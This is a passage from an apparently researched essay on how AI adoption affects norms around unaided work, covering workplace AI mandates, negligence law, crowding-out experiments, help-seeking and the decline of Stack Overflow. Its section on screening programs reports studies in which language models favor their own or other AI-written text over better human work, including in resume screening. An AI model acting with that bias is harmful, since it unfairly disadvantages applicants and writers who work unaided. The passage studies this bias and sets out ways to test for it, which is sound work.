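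Amazon's revised guidance for software engineers contains the same tension. In the October 2026 memo *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) concedes that measures like the number of tokens (small pieces of text) a model reads or writes are "deeply flawed". He also believes that they correlate well with useful output and that engineers who don't learn to use AI risk being left behind. According to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), he calls work that doesn't benefit from current AI tools "a finding, not a failing" and asks engineers to document the reasons. But he also encourages managers to look at the 10th percentile of AI users on their teams and find out why they use it so little.

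Neely (2026) points out in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* that an engineer who reports that AI didn't help may be in the group that managers are watching. A percentile makes this worse than a fixed target would, because someone is always in the bottom tenth, even if everyone on the team meets a target of 100 queries. Anyone auditing a review system should therefore ask whether it compares people with a fixed requirement or with each other. It would also help to compare the next reviews of engineers who reported that AI didn't help with those of similar colleagues.

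### The retreat from mandates in 2026

Many employers pulled back during 2026, mainly because of cost. In the spring, technology executives were still promoting "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. By July, companies' bills were rising without a similar rise in productivity.

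By mid-June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were limiting how much AI their staff could use, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Tokenminimizing*. Uber's limit was $1,500 per employee per month, according to Landymore. Amazon dropped an internal leaderboard in May after employees reportedly ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb it. Accenture tried to stop staff from using tokens on jobs like turning PDFs into slides, not long after tying promotions to AI use, according to Internetua's summary of a 404 Media report. Tangermann reports that a few employers have banned AI-written internal messages.

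A cap on AI spending doesn't remove a penalty for non-use. If a company also requires adoption, an employee has to use AI enough to count as an adopter without exceeding the cap. The promotion criteria are the documents to check, because a company can publicly abandon an AI-use leaderboard without changing them.

### When unaided judgment could count as negligence

Professionals who don't use AI may face negligence suits, a penalty their employers don't control. A patient or client can sue if a professional took less care than a reasonable member of the profession would have. Courts often look at what most practitioners do, so a descriptive norm can become a legal duty. If nearly all radiologists checked their scans with AI, a patient's lawyer could use that fact against one who didn't.

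American courts don't always wait for a practice to become common. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, on the ground that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a useful device. In a 1947 case, he expressed the underlying idea as a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

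*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. For a precaution that only lowers the risk, *P* is the amount by which it does so. If an AI check costs $5 and the possible loss is $500,000, the check would only have to prevent one loss in 100,000 cases to be worth its cost. Cheaper AI therefore makes unaided work harder to defend. But *B* includes the time spent on false alarms, which can cost far more than the software.

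Courts have mostly dealt with the misuse of AI rather than the failure to use it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge fined lawyers who had submitted case citations invented by ChatGPT. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) says lawyers may eventually have to use generative AI to do certain tasks competently, but it does not impose that duty now.

Experiments with mock jurors also suggest that liability for not using AI is not yet the main danger. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) presented participants with a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, compared with about 73% when an AI system had detected the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had missed the bleed too, about 50% sided with the patient,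 which was not a statistically significant difference from the result without AI.

For a radiologist worried about lawsuits, these results make overruling AI look much riskier than never consulting it. That could discourage some radiologists from using AI and those who do use it from trusting their own judgment. The experiment would better test whether wider adoption creates a penalty for not using AI if it told jurors that nearly every radiologist uses it. Liability for non-use is most plausible where a tool is cheap, widely used and demonstrably good at catching the error that caused the harm.

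### How a filter can treat ordinary behavior as an anomaly

Fraud and spam filters often look for behavior that is unusual compared with past data. Suppose a marketplace scores each seller by how common her pattern of behavior is. If *a* is the share of sellers who use agents, the frequency of a pattern *x* is

*f*(*x*) = *a* × *f*<sub>agent</sub>(*x*) + (1 − *a*) × *f*<sub>unaided</sub>(*x*).

Here *f*<sub>agent</sub> and *f*<sub>unaided</sub> are the frequencies of the pattern among sellers with and without agents. Agents rarely reply three hours late with typos, so for Dana the first term is close to zero and her score is roughly (1 − *a*) × *f*<sub>unaided</sub>(*x*). If the share of sellers using agents rises from 50% to 98%, her score falls to one twenty-fifth of what it was, even though her behavior hasn't changed. A filter that flags the rarest 2% of behavior could then flag every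 unaided seller.

A filter trained on outcomes may avoid this if unaided sellers complete their sales as reliably as others. But once the platform hides Dana's listings, she makes few sales, so the platform collects little evidence that buyers would have been satisfied with her. Retraining on the platform's own records won't correct the mistake. A better check is to let a small random sample of flagged sellers through and track how their sales turn out.

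### Programs that prefer machine-written text

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that language models favor text written by language models. The researchers gave models pairs of texts describing the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. They asked each model which item it would recommend, and showed each pair in both orders because some models tend to choose whatever comes first.

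They also asked people to choose without knowing who had written what. If people and models both preferred the machine's text, it might simply be better. The following figures are for text by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023:

| Item | People choosing the AI text | Models choosing the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Research papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

The gap was widest for products, the closest of the three to Dana's listing. The human comparison rests on only 13 research assistants, so the gap's exact size is uncertain. For film summaries written by the weaker GPT-3.5, people and models chose the AI text about equally often. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", in which people have to pay for a good AI model to get past other people's AI models. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, replies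 that the models weren't told who wrote each text, so the results may not reflect recognition of AI authorship. Someone whose text is passed over loses out whatever the reason, but if the models are responding to style, a good human editor might help her.

It also matters whether each model favors its own prose or all models favor the same prose, because in the first case a job applicant would have to guess which model an employer used. Żatuchin (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* and separated three effects: how attractive each model's writing was to all the others, how much each model favored AI text in general, and any extra preference for its own. The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it could be zero. For products, every model chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time. With these models,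 almost any good AI writer would have helped, and unaided writers were at a disadvantage with all of them.

Automated screening could cost applicants income if they write their own resumes. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 resumes that people had written before generative AI became common, had models write a new summary for each from the rest of its contents, and asked the models to pick the stronger summary. After statistical controls for quality, the larger models favored their own summaries over the human ones by 67% to 82%, on a measure where zero means no preference. They did this even in cases where human annotators judged the person's summary better.

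Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Each pool contained two versions of five candidates, one with the original summary and one with a summary written by the screening model, and the model chose four of the ten. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest gaps in fields like sales and accounting. Differences in experience would matter more in a real applicant pool, where candidates don't compete against copies of themselves. The bias shrank by 17% to 63% when the researchers told the model to ignore the text's source or combined its vote with those of smaller models.

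The models in these studies are old, but newer, better models seem to have the same problem. Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that recent models still preferred their own output to better human work. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) also finds a preference that doesn't depend on the candidate's quality. Polishing a resume with AI is still risky, though. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) identifies AI-polished prose as one of the features that most destabilize a model's verdict. And if an applicant passes the screening, her interviewer may think less of her for having used AI.

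### Detectors and call screening

AI detectors are meant to catch people who use AI, but they also flag people who wrote unaided. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors labeled about 61% of the essays as AI-generated. Many detectors look for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary. When ChatGPT was used to enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the detectors flagged only about 12%, so using AI this way would have made these writers less likely to be accused of using it.

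Detectors have improved a great deal since then. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial detector they tested wrongly flagged almost no human writing of moderate length. But even with a good detector, honest writers who are flagged become harder to believe as AI use spreads, for the same reason that claims of non-use do. If a detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, about 1 in 40 flagged essays is honest work when 30% of essays are AI-written, and about 1 in 800 when 90% are. An honest writer's chance of being flagged is 1% in both cases, but once flagged, she needs some way to show that she wrote the essay, such as saved drafts or a conversation about it.

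Phone call screening is a milder case. In 2025, Apple added an iPhone option that asks unknown callers for their name and reason for calling before the phone rings, and Google's Pixel phones have offered something similar since 2018. The screening applies to any unfamiliar number, so it doesn't single out people who call unaided. It could still put Dana at a disadvantage if buyers' and sellers' agents had an approved channel, because her call would then be the only contact that was checked. She could still get through by answering the questions herself. The main thing to measure is how many callers hang up before the phone rings even though the buyer would have wanted to speak to them.

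### How to test a screening program

An employer, regulator or vendor with access to a screening program can test it in roughly the same way as these researchers did.

1. Collect applications or messages that people wrote without AI, and have several different models rewrite them without changing the facts.
2. Submit both versions separately, in random order, and record the score, the final outcome and whether a person ever looked at them.
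3. Ask people who don't know the source to judge the same pairs. If they also prefer the rewritten version, the program may be responding to quality.
4. Test for a penalty on attitudes as well. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) provides a design for this: a model rewrites only the self-introduction in 566 resumes so that the candidate sounds either trusting or skeptical of AI. The skeptical versions stay professional and emphasize verification and human oversight.
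5. Collect enough applications. Detecting a drop in the acceptance rate from 30% to 20% takes about 290 applications of each kind, for the usual 80% chance of finding it.

A fair result may not last, because the vendor can replace the underlying model without changing anything the employer sees. It makes sense to repeat the test after each update.

### Can temporary, widely gamed mandates change a norm?

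Much of the evidence supports the objection that workplace mandates don't matter much for norms, since employees game them and companies soon abandon them. Someone who submits 200 queries to avoid a fine isn't following a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because she needn't believe that her colleagues think she ought to. Mandates can also cause resentment. Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford found that they may raise productivity at first, but that employees tend to feel devalued later and look for ways to "mindlessly check the box". The Washington Post's November 2026 article *Why mandating AI use in the workplace can backfire* draws on his research, and Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes the article at length.

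Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* describes how Karunakaran and two colleagues interviewed 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT company. Employees who were required to use AI felt that their work had lost its meaning. The researchers also followed two similar divisions of the law firm for nearly two years. One manager introduced an AI tool as a way to work faster, while the other asked paralegals which boring tasks it could take over and gave them training and time to explore. Paralegals in the second division used the tool 58% more. Persuasion and support probably do more to make AI use normal than a quota does.

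A temporary mandate to use AI can create a lasting habit. In an experiment at a large online education company in China, sales staff had to use an AI tool that suggested teachers for trial classes. CUHK Business School reports that they kept using it after the requirement ended, which the researchers had not expected. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* notes that staff had underused the tool before the experiment, even though the company had designed it to increase sales. This result is more relevant to the extinction of unassisted behavior than to stigma against it.

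Gaming can also mislead people about what others do. At the medical-device company, anyone who saw only query counts under the 200-query target would have overestimated genuine use by about 45%. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees also exaggerate how much AI has helped them. If colleagues believe these claims, the descriptive norm will exceed actual behavior. An employer that wants to know how people really work should ask them anonymously and keep the answers out of performance reviews.

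The objection is weaker for screening software. Companies retreated from mandates largely because they were paying for every token, and their employees could complain about a rule they had read. A screening program that rejects applicants who didn't use AI doesn't visibly add to the employer's bill, and the applicants rarely find out why they were rejected. These penalties could therefore last much longer than the quotas did.

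## How to tell whether an AI channel weakens the motive to act unaided

A practice can also weaken when nobody penalizes it. No buyer would mark Dana down for leaving out the spare cable and the ten minutes of advice. If she stopped offering them after an agent took over her sales, it might be because buyers now get the same advice from their own agents, or because she no longer feels she should bother. If the agents later failed, she would probably start giving advice again in the first case, but she might not in the second.

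Substitution means that people need an act less, while crowding out weakens their motive for it. A simple model shows why these are hard to tell apart. Suppose Dana gives advice when

*b* + *m* > *c*,

where *b* is how much good the advice would do, given whatever else the buyer can turn to, *m* is her motive for giving it (enjoying it, feeling she ought to, liking to be known for it) and *c* is the effort. If *b* and *m* are both 3 and *c* is 5, she gives the advice. If agents start answering most buyers' questions, *b* might drop to 1, and she stops. She also stops if *m* drops to 1 instead, and someone counting her favors would see no difference. But if the agents disappear, *b* goes back to 3, while *m* may stay where it is.

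### Three ways an incentive can weaken a motive

Research on crowding out has mostly dealt with payments and fines. It goes back to *The Gift Relationship* (1970), in which Richard Titmuss compared Britain, where blood donors were unpaid, with the United States, which bought part of its supply. He argued that paying for blood discourages people from giving it freely and attracts sellers who have a reason to hide their illnesses. A comparison of two countries can't isolate the effect of payment, but economists later found a plausible explanation for why payment would discourage donors, which is that it makes donating a less clear sign of generosity. If every donor receives $50, onlookers can't tell who is generous and who needs the cash, so people who gave partly for their reputation lose that reason to give. If this explanation is right, payment does the most harm when other people know about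 it.

An incentive can also make a duty seem like a transaction. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee report a survey of Swiss residents whose area was a candidate for a nuclear waste site. About 51% said they would accept the site. When the interviewers offered each resident thousands of dollars a year in compensation, only about 25% agreed, and raising the offer persuaded almost nobody else. Many residents seem to have been willing to accept the site as a civic duty but not for money.

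Finally, an incentive can feel controlling. In a 1971 experiment, the psychologist Edward Deci paid some students $1 for each puzzle they solved and then left them alone with the puzzles. They spent less of that time on the puzzles than students he had never paid. Praise didn't have this effect in a later study. Other researchers found that children who liked drawing drew less after getting a promised reward, but not after getting an unexpected one. An unexpected reward can't have been the reason a child was drawing, which may be why it didn't reduce drawing later.

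Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polania-Reyes (2012) reviewed 50 experiments in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* and found that crowding out was common. Incentives sometimes strengthened motives instead, but less often. The two also note that an incentive has a direct effect and an indirect effect through the motive. In the model above, a payment *p* makes the left side *b* + *m* + *p*. If *m* falls by less than *p*, people do more of the act even though their motive has weakened. Observing them while the payment is in place therefore can't show that the motive is intact. They also have to be observed after the payment stops.

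### A fine for late parents in Haifa

The best-known study to do this is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which followed ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at four, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. The contract with parents specified no consequence for lateness.

After four weeks, six randomly chosen centers announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents more than ten minutes late. The centers added it to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels, and the teacher who stayed late got none of it. For comparison, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of week 17, the centers dropped the fine without giving a reason. Averaging the results across centers gives the following numbers of late pickups per center per week:

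| Period | Six centers with the fine | Four centers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, fine in force | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, fine removed | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two explanations is that parents had thought of the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a rule of thumb, "Once a commodity, always a commodity," to explain why lateness stayed high.

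The other explanation involves no change in motive. At first, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and the center might have expelled their child. The fine led them to infer that the worst penalty was 10 shekels. They tested this over a few weeks, and they still knew it after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini say that their data can't rule out either explanation, though popular retellings tend to omit this caution.

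The data have also drawn criticism. Econlib quotes the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, who complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he wasn't allowed to speak to the teachers. The researchers then ran a second study of ten centers, whose managers agreed that Rubinstein could call them. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reports that lateness again rose under the fine, and this time rose significantly further after the fine ended. The model predicts this further rise if *m* stays low, since parents then have neither the old motive nor the fine to make them punctual. But parents who had learned that the center was lenient might be expected to behave the same way.

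### What a survey can refute

In *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (2020), Cherie Metcalf and colleagues used online survey experiments to try to reproduce the finding. Participants imagined being the parents in the day-care story or, in a second experiment, reporting their income for tax. The researchers randomly assigned them one of two fines or a measure based on social norms. Fines reduced how often participants said they would break the rules and how often they expected others to. When the fine ended, their answers returned to the original level. The fines hardly changed how much weight participants gave to social reasons for complying.

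These results count against the idea that people generally read a fine as permission. If they did, some sign of this should have appeared in their answers, as it did when Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked about compensation. The results are much weaker evidence about what parents do over several months. Survey respondents don't have a teacher waiting for them and can't see how she reacts when they come a little later each week. They may also predict their own behavior badly. Gneezy and Rustichini mention that many American day-care centers announce large late fees from the start, so a fine may not have changed how American respondents saw the arrangement.

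Field evidence on blood donation counts more strongly against a general theory of crowding out. In *Will There Be Blood?*, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2012) examined nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives. Drives that offered gifts attracted more donors, and the increase was larger when the gifts were more valuable. The share of people ineligible to donate did not rise, contrary to what Titmuss's argument would suggest. Part of the increase came from people who would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive that offered no gifts.

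More donations during an offer don't prove that the motive survived, for the reason given above. But in *Rewarding Volunteers* (2014), the same researchers randomly offered people gift cards worth $5 to $15 for donating and tracked their donations afterwards. The cards had no long-term effect. If they had crowded out the wish to give, later donations should have fallen below those of people who never got an offer.

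Incentives therefore crowd out motives in some settings and not in others, and it is hard to predict which. The Haifa centers may have been especially vulnerable because the contract left so much unspecified. Blood donors already knew what the Red Cross wanted and why, so they learned little from a gift card.

### Trust after a contract disappears

Withdrawing an AI agent is more like withdrawing a contract than ending a fine, because agents and contracts can both stand between two people who might otherwise have to trust each other. "Doing Away with Lawyers," in *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, describes an experiment on withdrawing contracts by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan (2002). One player received $8 and could keep it or pass it to a partner, which tripled it to $24. The partner could then split the money equally or keep $20 and return $4.

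Pairs played four rounds. In some pairs, the first player heard that the partner had chosen a binding contract, and then, after two rounds, that the partner had rejected it. First players passed the money on 100% of the time with the contract, but only about 40% of the time once it was gone. Players who never had contracts started at about 86% and showed no such drop. The researchers think players attributed their partner's good behavior to the contract, and so learned nothing about whether the partner was trustworthy.

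The same could happen on Marketplace. If agents enforced every deal, a buyer could make 20 purchases from Dana without finding out whether she was honest. If the agents then stopped working, he would have no more reason to trust her than to trust a stranger.

The experiment probably exaggerates this risk. A partner who turns down a contract seems to be planning to cheat, which alone would make people wary, while an outage doesn't reflect badly on anyone. A fairer test would remove the contract at random and tell both players that neither had chosen this. Contracts can also support trust in long relationships. WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* presents research by Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger that challenges the idea that contracts replace trust between companies. Malhotra and Murnighan think nonbinding promises avoid the problem,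 because people who keep a promise they could have broken still show something about themselves. An agent that only reminded Dana of her promise might therefore do less harm than one that enforced it.

### What carries over to AI

An AI channel mainly makes things easier, and it changes what effort shows about a person. Because it does this without paying or fining anyone, some of the older mechanisms are more relevant than others.

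The signaling mechanism carries over most directly, but it could work in either direction. Dana's advice may earn her more gratitude if buyers can tell she wrote it herself. If they can't, any part of her motive that came from their gratitude will weaken. Reframing is also plausible: a question to a colleague could go from being a normal part of working together to being an imposition, because the person asking could have asked a model. The feeling of being controlled fits AI mandates better than AI that people choose to use.

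AI makes one option easier without paying anyone to take it, so it causes much more substitution than a fine does. A drop in unaided behavior is therefore weaker evidence of crowding out than the rise in late pickups was at the Haifa daycares, where parents needed the teachers' time as much as before.

### Asking a model instead of a colleague

In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 American knowledge workers to imagine doing a task with or without AI, and then say whether they would involve a colleague. All used AI at work at least a few times a week. Each read ten scenarios about a presentation due the same day.

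On a five-point scale, the intention to seek help was 0.24 points lower when the scenario involved AI. It fell by 0.41 for brainstorming and 0.26 for proofreading. The drops for looking up information (0.12) and getting reassurance (0.17) were not statistically significant. Workers' comments mostly suggested that AI would substitute for colleagues' help. One worker said they would still value a colleague's help but would "need it less".

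Substitution doesn't fully explain the drop in help-seeking. Workers' intention to seek help was 0.31 points higher when they used AI in a workspace that colleagues could see than when they used it privately. The AI was equally capable in both cases, so need alone can't explain the gap. Workers said that the shared workspace saved them from having to explain the problem and showed that they had already tried. With private AI use, asking felt like more of an imposition. Some of the drop may therefore come from a new reluctance to bother people, which a team could reduce without giving up AI.

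The study measured intentions, not behavior. Its scale also averages how much workers would value a colleague's feedback with whether they would seek and use it. Separate results would be more informative, because a worker who values the feedback as much as before but seeks it less is probably not losing the motive.

Some evidence points the other way. Chow and colleagues cite research in which frequent AI use at work was associated with loneliness, but also with a greater need for company, which led employees to help their colleagues more. If this is common, AI could strengthen one motive for helping while reducing the occasions to help.

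Interviews with students tell us more about the person being asked. For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), Hou, Man and colleagues interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities in 2024. Thirteen described help requests that now went through AI. When they asked friends questions, the friends told them to ask ChatGPT or pasted in its answer. One student who didn't use AI still received AI-written code whenever she asked for a hint. Another said that classmates thanked her warmly for answers she had copied from ChatGPT, although she felt she had done "nothing".

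These stories are the closest parallel in the AI evidence to the day-care parents. A student who sends a friend to ChatGPT may no longer think of answering as something friends owe each other. The friend also learns how much patience to expect, much as parents in Haifa may have learned what the centers would tolerate. But the student might just believe that ChatGPT explains the topic better. Hou and colleagues call the changes anecdotal and had no earlier interviews for comparison. Seven students also brought up, unprompted, shame or stigma about using AI, so it had not become the respectable choice.

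### What the decline of question forums shows

The annual number of new questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell from 2.18 million in 2016 to 1.34 million in 2022 and 109,000 in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). The decline began before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and many users had complained of hostile moderation for years. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) likewise treats AI as accelerating the decline, but not as its only cause.

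Only some kinds of questions declined at first, which suggests that ChatGPT was substituting for help from other programmers. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports Sharma and Li's analysis of 9.3 million questions. In the months after ChatGPT's launch, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while those combining topics in new ways rose by 3.9%. If programmers had lost the urge to ask each other for help, both should have fallen. Research cited in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) also found that mainly newer users left, while experienced contributors stayed active.

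Later figures are harder to interpret. According to *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026), basic questions made up about 33% of the total before generative AI and only 6.7% three years after its release. But applying those shares to PPC Land's counts suggests that questions above the basic level also fell by about 96%, from roughly 74,000 a month in 2022 to about 3,000 in December 2025. AI models improved greatly over that period, so programmers may have stopped needing other people's help with most hard questions. They may also have left because the site had become too quiet to be useful, or because asking strangers no longer occurred to them. Monthly totals aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

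Reddit, a much broader discussion site, did not show the same decline. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared communities where people ask for information with other communities. It rules out a decline of more than 3.4% after the launch, although an earlier study had found a drop of 8.3% in Reddit's advice communities. If people had generally become less willing to ask others, help-seeking on Reddit would probably have fallen too. Something about Stack Overflow, such as how well a model could answer its questions or how it treated newcomers, probably explains most of the difference.

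All of these studies count questions, but crowding out may be more likely among the people who answer them, since they are unpaid. To detect it, a researcher would compare how often equally difficult questions got a good answer before and after AI became common, adjusting for the number of people still reading the questions.

### Motivation when the AI is gone

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested what happens right after people lose access to AI. In three randomized experiments with 1,222 people, some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where it could give them the answers. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and anyone could skip a problem.

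| Experiment | Solved: had AI / never had AI | Skipped: had AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The skip rates are the closest measure of motivation. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded anyone who had solved too few of the earlier problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. The second experiment fixed this by testing participants beforehand, and its difference in skip rates was not statistically significant. The difference in reading comprehension was significant, in a sample of 168. Together, these results are moderate evidence that people give up sooner after using AI, and stronger evidence that they perform worse.

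Even the higher skip rates don't necessarily mean weaker motivation. People without AI had just practiced on all the earlier problems, so the last three may have been easier for them. Those who had used AI may have been annoyed at losing a tool they had come to expect. A 2020 field experiment by Constança Esteves-Sorenson and Robert Broce raises the same issue about payments. When expected pay disappears, people may work less hard out of disappointment, even if they enjoy the task as much as before. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day.

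In the second experiment, 61% of AI users mostly asked for answers. They later skipped 13% of problems, while those who asked for hints skipped 5%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between the two groups could explain the gap.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. In the model, this would raise *c* and leave *b* and *m* unchanged. People could then stop a practice even though they still need it and still feel they should do it. The experiments can't show whether anyone feels less obliged to help others, because nobody else depended on the answers.

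AI may also affect people's motivation when they aren't using it. Nearly all of the introductory programming students interviewed for *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026) said AI had affected their motivation, sometimes just because they knew they could use it. Many enjoyed assignments less when AI removed the struggle, and some would have lost much of their confidence without it. Others said using AI only a little preserved their sense of accomplishment, and some felt more confident after seeing its limitations.

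### Questions that separate substitution from crowding out

So far, the direct evidence on AI fits substitution better than crowding out, although few studies were designed to distinguish the two. Anyone investigating a particular practice can ask the following questions.

| Question | Answer if people need the act less | Answer if they no longer feel they should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Where has the practice declined? | Mostly where AI does the job well | Also where AI is little help |
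| What happens when the AI is unavailable? | People soon resume the practice | They don't, even when someone needs it |
| How do people treat requests that AI can't handle? | They help as often as before | They help less often, or say it isn't their job |
| What do they think a decent person would do? | Help, if help is needed | Send the other person to an AI system anyway |

Dana's advice to buyers would suit an experiment. Researchers could give a random half of a group of sellers an agent for two months and then withdraw it, with notice, for another two. Before, during and after this period, test buyers would send every seller the same questions. Some would be general, such as how to pair a keyboard with a laptop, and others would need the seller's own knowledge, such as whether the space bar has ever stuck. The researchers would also ask sellers, as separate questions, whether they think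 they *ought* to answer and whether they think buyers need them to.

If sellers with agents stopped answering general questions but still answered those about their own keyboards, and resumed once the agents were gone, that would be substitution. If they neglected both kinds of question, felt less obliged to answer and didn't recover, crowding out would be the best explanation. A lasting drop among sellers who still think they should answer is harder to explain. They may now find typing replies tedious, or have forgotten how to explain things. In a real market, buyers may also have stopped asking, much as some Indian villagers lost informal lending partners after microfinance arrived. Whatever the cause, appealing to these sellers' sense of duty would do little good, because they never lost it.

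## What earlier institutions did to the informal practices they competed with

AI agents are too new for anyone to have watched them compete with an unassisted practice for ten years. Older institutions have competed with informal practices for much longer, and in a few cases researchers have measured what happened to the practice and to people who never used the institution.

### How to use a historical comparison

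A loose analogy can support almost any forecast, so it helps to ask the same questions about each case.

- What was the old practice, and what did people get from it?
- What was the new institution, and which part of the practice did it replace?
- Who stopped: only the people who used the institution, or others too?
- Were those who kept to the old practice worse off?
- Did anyone disapprove of them?

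The last two questions have to stay separate, since a practice can go extinct without any stigma.

Well-known cases are also unrepresentative, because historians and economists tend to study practices that shrank or that people fought over, and few write about those that continued much as before. The cases below can show how a practice may decline, but not how often this happens.

### Microfinance in Indian villages

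In many poor communities, neighbors lend each other rice, kerosene and small sums of money. This lending also works as insurance, because a household that has a bad month can borrow from one that doesn't. Microfinance lenders offer small formal loans, usually with weekly repayments, to households that banks rarely serve. These loans therefore replace part of what neighbors do for each other.

Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit*, studied how access to formal credit affected people's relationships. In 2006, a lender planned to enter 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. It had reached 43 of them by the end of 2010, when a crisis in the industry stopped its expansion. The researchers surveyed the villages in 2006 and again in 2012. They counted two households as linked if their members had any of 12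 kinds of contact, such as visiting, borrowing, giving advice or praying together.

The lender chose which villages to enter first, so the two groups might have differed anyway. A second study, in the city of Hyderabad, avoids this problem. Another lender entered 52 randomly chosen neighborhoods out of 104 in 2006 and the other 52 two years later. The same crisis ended its lending everywhere in 2010. When the researchers asked about relationships in 2012, nobody in either group could get these loans, but the early neighborhoods had received about four years of lending and the late ones about a year and a half.

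The most surprising results concern households that were unlikely to borrow. The researchers used an algorithm to predict which households would take loans if they could, both in places with the lender and in places without it. They could then compare similar pairs of households across the two groups of places.

| | Karnataka | Hyderabad |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance that any two households are linked | 11% (*p* = 0.077) | 22% (*p* = 0.062) |
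| Links between two unlikely borrowers | 5.8 points less likely to survive, from a base of 48.2% (*p* = 0.002) | 0.7 points less likely to exist, from a base of 2.7% (*p* = 0.004) |
| Unlikely borrowers' loans from friends | Down 562 rupees (*p* = 0.089) | No detectable change |
| Unlikely borrowers' loans from women's self-help groups | Down 845 rupees (*p* = 0.029) | Down 1,883 rupees (*p* = 0.021) |

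In the Karnataka microfinance villages, links between unlikely borrowers fell at least as much as links that involved likely borrowers. A rough calculation supports this. Only 18.5% of households took a loan, and if only their links had declined, those households would have had to lose nearly half of them to produce the overall drop.

These households also lost protection against bad months. When income fell by 100 rupees, an unlikely borrower cut non-food spending by about 6 rupees in Hyderabad's late neighborhoods and about 13 rupees in the early ones (*p* = 0.022 for the difference). Likely borrowers had no detectable loss of protection. Banerjee and colleagues don't claim that the missing links fully explain the loss among unlikely borrowers, since borrowers might also have become less willing to help the poor in other ways.

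### Why people who never borrowed lost their friends

Two households that don't want to borrow seem to have good reason to stay close, particularly if their other friends have less time or money for them, and standard models of how people form relationships predict that they will. Banerjee and colleagues therefore built a four-step model in which people decide how much to go out, but not whom they run into.

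1. Each person chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, such as the share of evenings spent at the tea shop.
2. The chance that two people meet is the product of their efforts.
3. Friends who meet stay friends, and friends who don't meet drift apart. Strangers who meet become friends if both want to.
4. Going out is therefore worth more when others go out, and each person adjusts to what the rest are doing.

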